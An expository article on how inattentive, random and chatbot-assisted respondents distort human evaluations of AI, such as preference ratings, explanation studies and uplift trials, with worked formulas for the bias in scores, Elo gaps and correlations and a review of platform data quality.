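# Inattentive and random respondents in human evaluations of AI: how they distort results, how to detect them and how to correct for them

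## Which respondents cause the problem, and which AI studies depend on them

In human evaluations of AI, researchers judge AI systems by asking people about them or watching people use them. They ask participants to compare chatbots' answers, predict what a model will do, or carry out a task with a model's help, and then publish an average. Some participants answer without attending to the content, and their answers go into the average with everyone else's. Survey researchers call these participants careless or inattentive respondents.

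*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset in which 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and rated each reply by dragging a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. One participant typed "Hello" three times and each time got the same reply from the same model: "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The participant rated it 10, 50 and 100. The mean is 53, which looks like a lukewarm opinion of the reply.

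Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether such ratings reflect real preferences, singled out this case as a non-attitude, meaning an answer from someone with no underlying preference to report. They may be right, but the participant may also have moved the slider without reading. Or the rating may have depended on the other replies on the screen, since PRISM's participants saw up to four models' replies together at the start of a conversation, and a plain greeting looks better next to a broken reply than next to a warm one. The three numbers are consistent with all of these explanations.

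### Three kinds of study

PRISM is an example of preference labeling, in which a person sees one or more AI responses and picks the best or rates each of them. Each such judgment is a preference label. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how developers use these labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way of training chatbots on human judgments. Annotators rank outputs, and where several people judged the same output, the developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority vote. They use the result to build a reward model, which can score any output, and then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs. A careless label can therefore end up in the training data. Researchers who only want to compare models skip the training and report each model's mean rating or the share of comparisons it wins. Kirk and colleagues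 recruited PRISM's participants through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, and paid them £9 an hour for a survey and six conversations, which took 70 minutes on average.

Explanation studies measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output. If people predict better after reading an explanation of the model, they have learned something from it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of the task. In forward simulation, the participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input, the output and the explanation, and then predicts the model's output for an altered input. Studies measure the accuracy of these predictions, usually compared with that of people who saw no explanation. Human studies are hard to run at scale, so researchers increasingly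 use language models to make the predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both human participants and language models. Using a language model avoids the problem of bored participants, but the model may predict the output without using the explanation, and then the study no longer tests whether the explanation helps.

An uplift trial measures the difference in performance on a task between people with and without access to AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience on five laboratory tasks, in person, over eight weeks. They all had four hours of training with current language models and were then randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus such models. Participants are expensive, so their numbers can be small. In *LLM Novice Uplift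 on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which used computer-based tasks, ten people without a science background worked through the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, so one person who stopped trying would have been a tenth of that sample. Another 47, who had a scientific or technical background and could program, typically did one long task each.

### How a response comes to carry no information

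The simplest case is the random respondent, a careless respondent whose answers have no connection with the question. Random respondents score at the chance level, 1/2 with two options and 1/4 with four. *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2023) points out that people who take online studies one after another can earn money faster by picking answers at random.

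Other careless respondents click in a pattern that can look like an opinion. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), participants clicked one of two buttons to assign each of 63 tasks to a human worker or an AI worker. The researchers randomly varied the button order between participants. Someone who clicked the left button every time would have seemed to strongly prefer human workers or AI workers, depending on which button was on the left. Over many such participants, these apparent preferences would average out to an even split. If the button order had been the same for everyone, they would have added up to a false preference for the type of worker on the left.

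Participants can also lose attention partway through, for example by answering the first twenty questions properly and the last forty without paying attention. Many of their responses are careless even though they don't click through the whole study like a bot, so it matters whether a researcher counts careless people or careless responses. Overall accuracy can't reliably identify this pattern, because full attention on most items with lapses on the rest can produce the same score as mild attention throughout.

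Misunderstanding is different, because the participant may be trying hard. Suppose the instructions ask for the more harmful of two responses and a participant thinks they ask for the less harmful one. This person's answers will be worse than random, because they will consistently pick the wrong response. Researchers often can't tell confusion from inattention. For example, one PRISM participant gave a score of 91 to a reply that merely repeated the participant's message word for word, which Ghafouri and colleagues attributed to "task confusion or inattention".

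Other participants give up. In a ten-minute survey, they close the window and leave partial data or none. In an eight-week laboratory trial, they may stop attending or keep attending after they have given up, and the researchers have to decide how to record the tasks they did not finish. A task that nobody seriously attempted can be recorded as a failure, just like one that somebody attempted and failed.

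Chatbots have added two more possibilities, AI-assisted responses, for which a human participant used a chatbot, and survey agents, which are AI systems that complete a study with no human involved. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, treat these as parts of a continuum. At the mild end, a participant has a chatbot translate the instructions or tidy a sentence. Further along, the participant pastes the questions into the chatbot to save effort or earn more. At the far end, an agent reads and accepts the consent form and fills in every page, and the same person may be running it in several studies at once.

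How much harm respondents do by using AI depends on the study's purpose. According to *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), help with editing would leave a survey's results intact, while answers that a language model wrote without human input are a serious threat to validity. Some studies allow AI use. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which collected a human baseline (the human score with which an AI system's score is compared), the researchers told 424 Prolific participants that they could use AI tools to look things up but must not rely on AI exclusively. That rule is hard for participants to follow and even harder for researchers to enforce. A chatbot's answer is seldom random and may well be correct, but it contains no information about the respondent, so it can raise a human score where random clicking would lower it.

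Careless humans may still be a larger problem than AI agents. The tools in *A Penny for Your Prompts* often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people. Two researchers, Sulik and Litman, both call careless humans the larger problem in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. But Litman's own studies ran from 2018 to 2023, before browser agents were easy to get, so they can't show whether this is still true.

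### Disagreement and the absence of an opinion

Honest disagreement is different from careless answering. Two attentive people can read the same pair of answers about abortion and prefer different ones. Coyne argues that whether this counts as error depends on the annotators' role. If their job is to apply the developer's standards to new cases, the developer can treat disagreement as noise. If they represent the public, their disagreement is part of the finding, and removing people for being in the minority would falsify it.

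A person can also attend carefully and have no settled opinion to report. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that this is true of most people on most political issues. They answer from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads, and may well answer differently if asked again later. *Estimating Public Opinion from Surveys* (2024) quotes a message from an anonymous respondent who had been made to choose an answer on a subject they knew very little about, and who wanted the answer considered "forced and therefore invalid". This respondent was attentive enough to write to the researchers about the questionnaire, but their answer still had almost no value as data.

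So unstable answers are weak evidence of carelessness. The "Hello" ratings could come from a participant who wasn't reading, in which case the researcher might drop all of that participant's data. But they could also come from a participant who had no view about greetings, and whose ratings of other conversations may be good.

### Why people answer with less effort

The standard account of low-effort answering comes from the psychologist Jon Krosnick, who in 1991 applied Herbert Simon's term satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough, to survey responses. Answering a question well takes four steps: interpreting it, searching memory for relevant information, combining that information into a judgment, and translating the judgment into one of the options offered. Krosnick's review *Survey Research* (1999) uses the term weak satisficing for when a respondent takes all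 four steps, but less thoroughly. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips the memory search and the judgment, looks for an answer that will seem reasonable, and picks one arbitrarily if they can't find one.

Respondents who take shortcuts may pick the first acceptable option, agree with whatever the question asserts, choose the midpoint of the scale, give a whole list of different things the same rating, say "don't know" or, in the extreme case, choose at random. Because this behavior ranges from slight laziness to random clicking, many respondents will fall somewhere in between when a method sorts them into attentive and careless. Good evidence supports part of this account. Every study in the review that found an order effect when respondents read the options for themselves found that they favored the early ones, as one would expect of people who stop at the first acceptable answer.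 Order effects were also stronger among respondents with more limited cognitive skills.

Krosnick expects satisficing to increase with the difficulty of the task and to decrease with the respondent's ability and motivation. In AI evaluation, at least difficulty and motivation are a problem. Comparing two long answers on an unfamiliar subject is difficult, and by the fiftieth pair it is tedious. People who answer a political or product survey may hope to change something, but *A Penny for Your Prompts* observes that participants in scientific surveys get no direct benefit from their answers beyond the pay.

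And the pay often rewards speed. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) included an attention check (an item whose answer shows whether the respondent read it) in every batch of ten questions for precisely this reason: Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, pays its workers by the completed task. An hourly rate in a paper does not always mean otherwise, because researchers commonly work out a fixed payment from the time they expect a study to take. Take a 20-minute study at $12 an hour, which comes to $4. A participant who clicks through it in five minutes earns the same $4, or $48 an hour. (The five minutes are an illustration.)

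*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses an economic model in which an annotator chooses a quality of work, η, between 0 and 1. Effort rises with η, and rises more steeply as η approaches 1, so going from 0.95 to 0.96 takes more effort than going from 0.50 to 0.51. If payment doesn't depend on η, extra effort earns the annotator nothing, and an annotator who cared only about money would choose the lowest η that still gets the work accepted.

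Most people don't care only about money, and the evidence on pay is mixed. Lebrun and colleagues cite an experiment by Hamby and Taylor in which paid Mechanical Turk workers were more likely to satisfice than students who took part for course credit, but those groups differ in many ways besides their reward. They also cite a finding that realistic differences in the rate of pay made no difference to data quality. The two findings are compatible because a higher fixed payment makes a study worth more to participants whether they answer carefully or rush. In the Association for Psychological Science article, Sulik suggests that researchers take their own survey, or have an honest friend take it, to find out how frustrating and boring it is.

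### Why the problem stays hidden

Careless answers rarely look strange once they are averaged, because their effects have other plausible explanations, some of them interesting enough to publish. In a test with right answers, they pull the score toward the chance level, as difficult questions would. In an explanation study, they shrink the gap between people who read the explanation and people who did not, as a useless explanation would. In a comparison of two chatbots, they move the result toward an even split, which a reader will naturally take to mean that the public is divided.

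Agreement between annotators is the usual safeguard, but a limited one, because low agreement may come from carelessness, unclear instructions or real differences of opinion. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) warn that agreement scores don't separate real subjectivity from faults in task design. They read 284 recent computational linguistics papers in which people judged long AI-written texts. Only 6% of the papers described any filtering of the data, such as attention checks, and 22% described any procedure for ensuring annotation quality. Most (65%) did not say which platform the annotators came from, and only 29% gave information about pay. These figures count any mention, however brief. But they cover only what the papers reported, and some researchers will have checked their data without saying so. Many of the papers that described their annotators had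 also used students, domain experts or the authors themselves, who have less reason to click at random than strangers paid by the task.

When researchers report on data quality, they often give only a count of exclusions. The task-allocation study with the 63 button presses recruited 344 people, of whom 107 failed its quality criteria. After also removing repeat participants and surplus recruits, the researchers kept 200. This account is more candid than most, but readers still can't tell from it how many of the 200 were careless or how many of the 107 had been paying attention.

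## What random answers do to an estimate

Suppose 100 people take a test with two options per question. Eighty of them read the questions and get 90% right, and the other 20 click at random and get about half right. The average score is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, which doesn't match either group's score.

Write c for the careless share, A for the average score of the attentive respondents and g for the chance level. Then:

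observed score = (1 − c) × A + c × g

Subtracting g from both sides gives a form that is often easier to use:

observed score − g = (1 − c) × (A − g)

If a fraction c of respondents answer at random, the average score moves toward chance by c times the distance between the attentive score and chance. The same share of random respondents therefore lowers a score more when attentive people score further above chance. In the example, attentive people score 90%, which is 40 points above the chance level of 50%, and the average loses a fifth of that distance, or 8 points. If they had scored 55%, the average would have lost only 1 point.

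If the average is taken over responses, c is the share of responses that are careless, so someone who answers 20 questions properly and 40 carelessly counts as two-thirds careless. The equation still works, provided that the lapses fall evenly on easy and hard questions. If they come mostly at the end, A describes how well people did on the early questions. A is always the score of those who paid attention, so if the careless respondents would have done worse even when trying, the equation can't recover what the whole sample would have scored had everyone paid attention.

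Careless answers need not be random. Kim (2026), in *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding*, works with a more general version that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964:

P₀ = (1 − ε)P + εQ

The distribution of all the responses is P₀ = (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the distribution of the engaged responses and ε is the fraction that comes from some other distribution, Q, which can have any shape. If the careless respondents guess at random, Q gives every option the same probability. If they paste the questions into a chatbot, Q is the distribution of the chatbot's answers, and the average score can rise. For example, if attentive people score 70% and a fifth of the participants submit answers from a chatbot that scores 95%, the observed human score is 75%.

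As Kim notes, ε and Q are difficult to work out from the responses alone. An observed 82% could come from a sample in which four fifths score 90% and the rest guess, or from one in which everybody pays attention and scores 82%. Even a researcher who knew that a fifth of the answers were careless, but not how many of those were right, could only place the attentive score between 77.5% (if all the careless answers were right) and 100%. To say more, researchers need attention checks or further assumptions, such as those of a mixture model, which estimates the size and behavior of hidden groups.

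### Comparing two groups

Most studies compare groups, and this helps. If both groups have the same careless share and their careless members guess, the term c × g is the same on both sides and cancels:

observed difference = (1 − c) × true difference

Suppose attentive people get 60% of two-option questions right with an explanation and 50% without. If 30% of answers are random (c = 0.3), the observed scores are 57% and 50%, so the measured effect is 7 points instead of 10.

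Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, derive the same relation for survey experiments. They show that the effect in the whole sample equals the effect among engaged respondents multiplied by their share of the sample. They have to assume that the treatment has no average effect on people who don't engage with it, which is plausible when the treatment is a text to read. They reanalyzed a 2014 experiment by Berinsky, Margolis and Sances, in which 376 respondents read an article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally that emphasized either free speech or public safety. The public-safety version lowered support for allowing the rally by 35.9 percentage points in the whole sample and by an estimated 47.9 points among engaged respondents. The ratio of these effects suggests that about three-quarters of the sample was engaged. Both effects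 are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 27 to 45 points and 34 to 62 points, respectively. The larger effect among engaged respondents follows from the assumption, so it isn't a separate finding.

A smaller effect is harder to detect. If random answers shrink an effect to 0.7 of its true size and the answers vary as much as before, the standard error must also fall to 0.7 of its old value for the study to have the same chance of detecting the effect. The standard error of a difference, which measures how much the difference would vary between repeated studies, is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the sample must be 1/0.7², or about 2.04, times as large. In general, if a share c of respondents answer at random, the sample must be about 1/(1 − c)² times as large.

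In the example with the explanation, a researcher needs about 385 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level. If 30% of people guess, the researcher needs about 793 per group. A researcher who doesn't know about the guessing and recruits 385 per group has about a 50% chance of detecting the effect.

Medical researchers and economists know this rule from studies in which some people don't take the drug or don't join the program. *Compliance in clinical trials*, a review, reports that the required sample doubles with 30% non-compliance and triples with 40%, under certain assumptions. The formula gives 2.04 and 2.78 times. According to the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, a study needs 4 times the sample if half of the treatment group joins the program, and 100 times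 if a tenth joins.

The rule can underestimate how many people a study needs, because guessing can also make the answers vary more. Suppose the true scores are 95% and 85%. With full attention, about 137 people per group are enough. With 30% guessing between two options, the scores become 81.5% and 74.5%. Right-or-wrong answers vary more when the average is closer to 50%, so the study needs about 546 people per group, four times as many rather than the twice as many given by the rule.

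Excluding careless participants requires fewer recruits than keeping them and enlarging the sample to compensate. Penn State's *Adjustment Factors for Sample Size Calculations* divides the required sample by (1 − W) when a proportion W will withdraw, and the same arithmetic applies to people whom the researcher excludes. If 30% of recruits were careless, a study that needs 400 attentive participants would have to recruit 571 if the researcher could identify and exclude every careless one, compared with about 816 if they all stayed in. Real attention checks don't identify careless people perfectly, and exclusions can introduce other biases.

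When the two groups are equally careless, the expected difference keeps its sign because 1 − c is positive. Random answers can then hide an effect, but they can't make a benefit look like a harm except by chance in a small sample. They could therefore explain a null result, but they are a poor explanation for a clear positive one.

### When one group pays less attention

Give the treatment group a careless share of c₁ and the control group c₀:

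observed difference = (1 − c₁)(A₁ − g) − (1 − c₀)(A₀ − g)

Now suppose the treatment does nothing. Attentive people score 80% on two-option questions in both groups, but 30% of the control group is careless and only 10% of the treatment group. The control group's observed score is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%, and the treatment group's is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. The result is a false gain of 6 points. When the attentive scores are equal, the formula reduces to (c₀ − c₁) × (A − g), here 0.2 × 30 points. The false gain is therefore larger on an easy task, where attentive people score far above chance, than on a hard one.

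Random assignment doesn't prevent this bias, because it makes the groups alike at the start, and the difference in attention arises afterwards from what each group has to do. A long explanation may tire people, while a chatbot may keep them interested in a task they would otherwise click through. The bias can be large enough to reverse a real effect. For example, an explanation might raise attentive people's average score from 80% to 85% but be so tedious that 30% of its readers stop paying attention, compared with 10% of the control group. The observed scores would then be 74.5% with the explanation and 77% without, making a helpful explanation look harmful.

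A larger sample makes the false 6-point gain more likely to reach statistical significance. This would happen in about 16% of studies with 100 people per group and about 87% of studies with 1,000 per group.

Whether to call the gain false depends on the research question. If people work harder because they have a chatbot, the chatbot did raise their scores, and that may be all an employer cares about. The gain still wouldn't be evidence that the chatbot's answers taught them anything. Nakamura and Imai allow for treatments that increase engagement, but they estimate the effect on everyone who would be engaged under treatment. That group includes people who would not have stayed engaged without it, so the estimate also counts the benefit of staying engaged.

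When a study compares people with an AI system, inattention can lower the human score but doesn't affect the AI system's. Suppose attentive people score 90% on a test with four options per question and an AI system scores 80%. If a fifth of the human participants guess at random, the human average drops to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 25% = 77%, and the AI system appears to outperform people even though it scores 10 points lower than attentive participants.

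### Ratios and rare answers

Researchers often report a ratio, such as "twice as likely to succeed". Suppose a fifth of each group makes no effort on a laboratory task that nobody can complete by luck. If half of the attentive people complete it with AI help and a quarter complete it without, the observed rates are 40% and 20%. The difference shrinks from 25 percentage points to 20, but the ratio is still 2 because both rates are multiplied by 0.8.

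If the task is a question with four options, the same careless people get a quarter of the answers right by guessing. This adds 5 points to each group's score, which raises the lower score proportionally more. The observed rates become 45% and 25%, and the ratio falls to 1.8.

Inattentive respondents distort some statistics similar to this ratio even when they never succeed by guessing. In the laboratory example, the true odds of success (successes divided by failures) are 1 with AI and 1/3 without, an odds ratio of 3. At the observed success rates of 40% and 20%, the odds ratio is 2.67. The ratio of failure rates also changes, from 50/75 (0.67) to 60/80 (0.75). So the odds ratios that papers using logistic regression usually report are distorted even in cases where the ratio of success rates is not.

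When the score expected from guessing is known, a researcher can subtract it from both groups' scores before taking their ratio. Random answers then leave the ratio unchanged, as long as the careless share is the same in both groups. For example, attentive scores of 75% and 50% on a four-option test are 50 and 25 points above chance, a ratio of 2. If 20% of each group answers at random (c = 0.2), the scores become 65% and 45%, which are 40 and 20 points above chance, so the ratio is still 2.

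Random answers distort an estimate most when the answer being measured is rare. Suppose raters judge whether a chatbot's reply is dangerous, the true rate is 1%, and 5% of the judgments are random choices between yes and no. The observed rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45%, and more than 70% of the "yes" answers are random. If a second chatbot gives dangerous replies 2% of the time, its observed rate is 4.4%, so it appears to give them only about 28% more often than the first chatbot, when it actually gives them twice as often.

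*A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (Atsusaka and Stevenson, 2020) studies this inflation in surveys about sensitive behavior. In a crosswise question, the respondent sees a sensitive statement, such as being willing to bribe a police officer to avoid a traffic ticket, next to a harmless one whose frequency is known, such as having a mother born in the last three months of the year. The respondent reveals only whether exactly one of the statements is true. Nobody can tell whether the sensitive statement is true of a particular respondent, but the researcher can calculate the share of people for whom it is. Random answers move this estimate toward 50%, most strongly when the true share is near zero. The basic equation with g = 1/2 describes this effect exactly. Earlier studies had estimated that between 12% and 30% of respondents to crosswise questions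 were inattentive, and at those levels a true share of 5% would be estimated as 10.4% or 18.5%. Critics had complained that the technique produces false positives, and Atsusaka and Stevenson think inattentive respondents are probably the main reason.

Ordinary questionnaires have the same weakness. In *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023) gave psychiatric questionnaires to 386 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and 13.0% scored in the clinical range for hypomania or mania. That share fell to 4.0% after the researchers removed everyone who had given an impossible or highly improbable answer elsewhere in the questionnaires. The lower figure is close to the 5% they cite for the general population over a year.

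### Correlations that do not exist

Researchers have traditionally treated careless answers as noise that weakens correlations. Huang, Liu and Bowling (2015), in *Insufficient Effort Responding*, argued that they can also confound results. The mechanism is simple once the sample is split into its two groups. Suppose two measures, X and Y, are unrelated among attentive people and also unrelated among careless people. In the combined data, their covariance (the quantity from which a correlation is calculated) is:

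c × (1 − c) × (gap in average X) × (gap in average Y)

Mixing careless and attentive respondents creates a correlation between two measures when the groups' averages differ on both. If the averages are the same on either measure, mixing the groups creates no correlation.

Random answers are likely to create a false correlation when one of the measures is skewed. For example, a study might use a questionnaire on emotional dependence on chatbots, scored from 0 to 1, and a test of how well people notice a chatbot's errors. Most attentive people report little dependence, so they average 0.1 on the questionnaire, while random clicking averages 0.5. On the test, attentive people score 80% and careless people 50%. If 15% of respondents are careless, and the standard deviations within each group are 0.2 for the questionnaire and 0.15 for the test, the correlation is about −0.34. The researcher would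 report that dependent users are worse at noticing errors, but the users who scored as dependent would largely be people who read neither the questionnaire nor the test. If attentive people had averaged 0.5 on the questionnaire, the careless people would have produced no correlation.

Zorowitz and colleagues simulated both situations, also with 15% careless respondents. The correlation was −0.31 when symptoms were rare and −0.01 when they were moderately common. They then looked for the effect in their 386 participants, who had done a learning task after filling in the questionnaires. The 85 people (22%) with impossible or improbable answers averaged 10.2 on the hypomania scale, compared with 3.9 for everyone else. With all participants included, scores for hypomania, depression and anxiety correlated with almost every measure of performance on the task. Without the 85, many of these correlations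 disappeared, including those with depression. Removing the same number of people at random left most of the correlations in place, so the smaller sample was not the main reason.

Excluding only participants who performed at chance on the learning task made little difference, because most of those who were careless on the questionnaires had done better than chance on the task. In a second study, with a harder task, either kind of exclusion removed the false correlations. False positives also became more common as the sample grew because, as with differential inattention, more data makes a biased estimate more precise. This increase did not occur when only 5% of participants were careless.

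Removing inattentive participants could also remove a real relationship, because depressed people may find it harder to concentrate. Zorowitz and colleagues checked this with patients diagnosed with depression, who failed an attention check in 10 of 45 sessions, compared with 6 of 20 for healthy participants. This is reassuring, but the sample is small and covers only depression.

Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026), in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*, reanalyzed large datasets in which psychiatric traits correlated with people's confidence in their own judgments. They concluded that these correlations may be largely due to inattention and to a habit of choosing high or low ratings whatever the question. *Careless Responding* (2024) used data from three high-profile articles with strict participant screening and found that many of the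 published effects would have been larger, some dramatically, if the careless participants had been kept in.

Where attentive people show a relationship between two measures, random answers weaken it, just as they shrink a difference between groups. However, *More than just noise* (2026) summarizes evidence that careless answers weaken correlations between single questionnaire items but can inflate correlations between the broader traits that sets of items measure. To predict whether a correlation will rise or fall, a researcher needs to know how far the careless answers lie from the attentive average on each measure.

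### Win rates and Elo ratings

Leaderboards often turn preference labels into Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. The gap between two players depends on p, the share of games that the stronger one wins:

Elo gap = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A model that attentive judges prefer 90% of the time is about 382 points ahead. If a fifth of the judgments are random, the observed win rate is 82%, and the gap falls to about 263. The Elo formula stretches differences between high win rates, so the compression is uneven. The following illustrations all use c = 0.2:

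| Attentive win rate | Observed win rate | True Elo gap | Observed Elo gap | Share of gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 70 | 56 | 20% |
| 75% | 70% | 191 | 147 | 23% |
| 90% | 82% | 382 | 263 | 31% |
| 99% | 89.2% | 798 | 367 | 54% |

The gap between two closely matched models shrinks by about a fifth, much as an ordinary difference would, but a very strong model's lead over a weak one shrinks by more than half. A model that won every comparison judged by an attentive respondent would have an observed win rate of only 90%, so no direct comparison could show a gap of more than 382 points.

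Because of this uneven compression, random judgments can put models in the wrong order if the models have been compared with different opponents. Suppose model X has been compared only with a weak model, Z, and attentive judges prefer X 99% of the time. Model Y has never been compared with X or Z, but attentive judges prefer it to a middling model 90% of the time, and prefer the middling model to Z 75% of the time. These judgments correctly put X ahead, at 798 points above Z, while Y is 382 + 191 = 573 points above Z. If a fifth of the judgments are random, X is 367 points above Z and Y is 263 + 147 = 410, so Y leads even though every comparison still has the right winner. Random answering at an equal rate can't reverse a direct comparison, but it can reverse the order of ratings built up through intermediate opponents. Leaderboards with many judgments on many pairs of models are much less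 vulnerable to this than a chain of three models.

### Patterned answers and the order of options

The calculations so far assume that careless people guess. They also work for people who always click on the same side, as long as the software randomizes which model's response appears there. The basic equation then holds with g = 1/2.

Inattentive judges can reverse a result when the models' answers appear in a fixed order. Suppose attentive judges prefer model B 60% of the time, B is always on the right, and a fifth of the judgments come from people who always click left. B's observed win rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 0% = 48%, so B loses even though attentive judges prefer it. With a random order, B's win rate would have been 58%.

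How often the software randomizes the order also matters. If the order varies only between participants, as in the task-allocation study, people who always click on one side may not cancel one another out in a small sample. Suppose 50 participants make 63 choices each, and 10 of them always click left. If each participant keeps one order throughout, chance differences in who gets which order typically move the overall result by about 3 percentage points. If the order changes at random with every question, the result typically moves by about 0.4 points.

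*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, who chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Software varied the proposals' features at random, so random answers would, on average, shrink a preference but not create one. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more popular than those that put innovation first. About 61% of respondents passed a demanding attention check, which told them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". If everyone who failed had chosen at random, the gap among those who passed would have been about 12/0.61, or 20 points. The preferences of those who passed were only slightly stronger than in the whole sample, so many of the people who failed must have read the proposals.

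Rating scales are harder to protect because they have no chance level. As a group, careless respondents usually score closer to the midpoint of a scale than attentive ones do, according to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025). But they can also favor one side. Zorowitz and colleagues found that their careless participants favored the right half of the scale. *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection in Visual Analogue Scale Data* (2025) estimated that 8% of respondents to a questionnaire with sliders were careless and that they tended toward the left, with an average about 35% of the way along the slider. If attentive people gave an average rating of 70 out of 100 and 8% of respondents were careless in this way, the overall average would be 67.2. It would be 68.4 if the careless ratings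 averaged 50.

People who give similar answers to everything can also reverse the sign of a correlation. In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) used 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Anyone who agrees with one should disagree with the other, so the answers should correlate negatively. Most pairs correlated negatively on the recruitment platforms Prolific and Connect, but 26 of the 27 correlated positively in an open sample of 400 people from Mechanical Turk. The correlation for the two statements about talking was −0.48 on Prolific and +0.46 on Mechanical Turk.

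Random clicking could only have brought these correlations closer to zero. To make them positive, many people must have given similar answers to both statements, some agreeing with both and others disagreeing with both. Shuffling the statements would not have helped, since someone who agrees with everything does so in any order. Wording half of the items in the opposite direction and reversing their scores before averaging does help, because it puts a person who agrees with everything in the middle of the scale. This does little harm if attentive people also average near the middle, but if they average near one end, that person still looks unusual.

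## How many respondents are careless or let a chatbot answer

Published estimates of the share of careless respondents range from almost none to almost all. Much of this variation comes from where researchers recruited participants and what they counted as bad data, so anyone who uses one of these estimates to plan a study needs to know both.

### Mechanical Turk

The worst figures come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its website (Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2026). Many older studies used its workers, and people who rely on those studies still need to know how bad the data were.

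Kay also recruited 600 Mechanical Turk workers in November 2024 who had each completed more than 500 tasks and had more than 95% of their work approved. This filter is meant to select reliable people, but their answers to 26 of the 27 pairs of contradictory statements still correlated positively. Kay then excluded everyone who spent less than two seconds per statement, gave the same answer to more than half of the statements in a row, or failed at least two of four items that told them which option to choose. This removed 47% of the open sample and 61% of the high-approval sample. Among the remaining respondents, 18 of the 27 correlations in the open sample and 7 in the high-approval sample were still significantly positive. Since workers with high approval ratings failed these checks more often, the people paying them had evidently been approving careless work.

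Kay also calculated a correlation for each person across the 27 pairs. It was positive for 48% of the open sample and 43% of the workers with high ratings, compared with 1% of participants on CloudResearch's Connect and none on Prolific. Someone who clicks without reading will have a positive correlation about half the time, so probably well over half of the Mechanical Turk respondents were careless.

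Many researchers blamed bots. In 2022, Webb and Tangney reported that less than 3% of the responses in their Mechanical Turk sample came from humans. According to the Association for Psychological Science article, Sulik objected that Webb and Tangney used raw data without basic quality checks, counted people who had not finished, and assumed that anyone who failed an attention check was a bot. Answers to one of Kay's questions also suggest that some respondents were human. When Kay asked participants whether they were a large language model, 37% of the open sample said yes, but another 27% answered "English", perhaps because they thought the question was about the language they spoke.

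*The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* (Jaffe, Moss and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies over five years on Mechanical Turk, Lucid and other platforms, and traces most of the bad data to fraudulent users outside the United States. Litman, a team member, described some of the evidence to the Association for Psychological Science. The researchers showed Mechanical Turk workers with a history of poor data pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The workers also guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, a well-known human bias. When the team held video interviews with respondents who had looked like bots, the interviewees were people, many of whom spoke little English.

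This is good evidence about who ran the bad accounts, but it can't show how common such accounts were, because the researchers chose workers with bad records. Litman also cofounded CloudResearch, which sells tools for screening out such respondents.

### Prolific and CloudResearch

*Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compared participants from Mechanical Turk, Prolific, CloudResearch, the survey company Qualtrics and a pool of undergraduates. It counted participants as high quality if they responded meaningfully to the questions, and as low quality if they contributed only noise. Participants from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely than the others to pass attention checks, follow instructions and give meaningful answers.

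According to Kay, Douglas and colleagues classed 73.6% of the Mechanical Turk participants as careless. At the same base pay, each high-quality participant cost them $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $1.90 on Prolific. If fees were similar, roughly 60% of Prolific participants were high-quality, compared with 26.4% on Mechanical Turk. Kay's results from Prolific look much better, but a person can pass Kay's test just by noticing that two plain statements contradict each other. Sulik's rule of thumb is that 5% to 10% of online data are junk, depending on the platform.

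The largest recent comparison of platforms is by Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They recruited 5,200 people from ten platforms and scored them on seven aspects of data quality. Direct panels, which manage their own participants, did better on nearly every measure than hybrid platforms, which did better than marketplaces that combine participants from many suppliers. Direct panels charged more but cost the least per respondent who met the quality thresholds.

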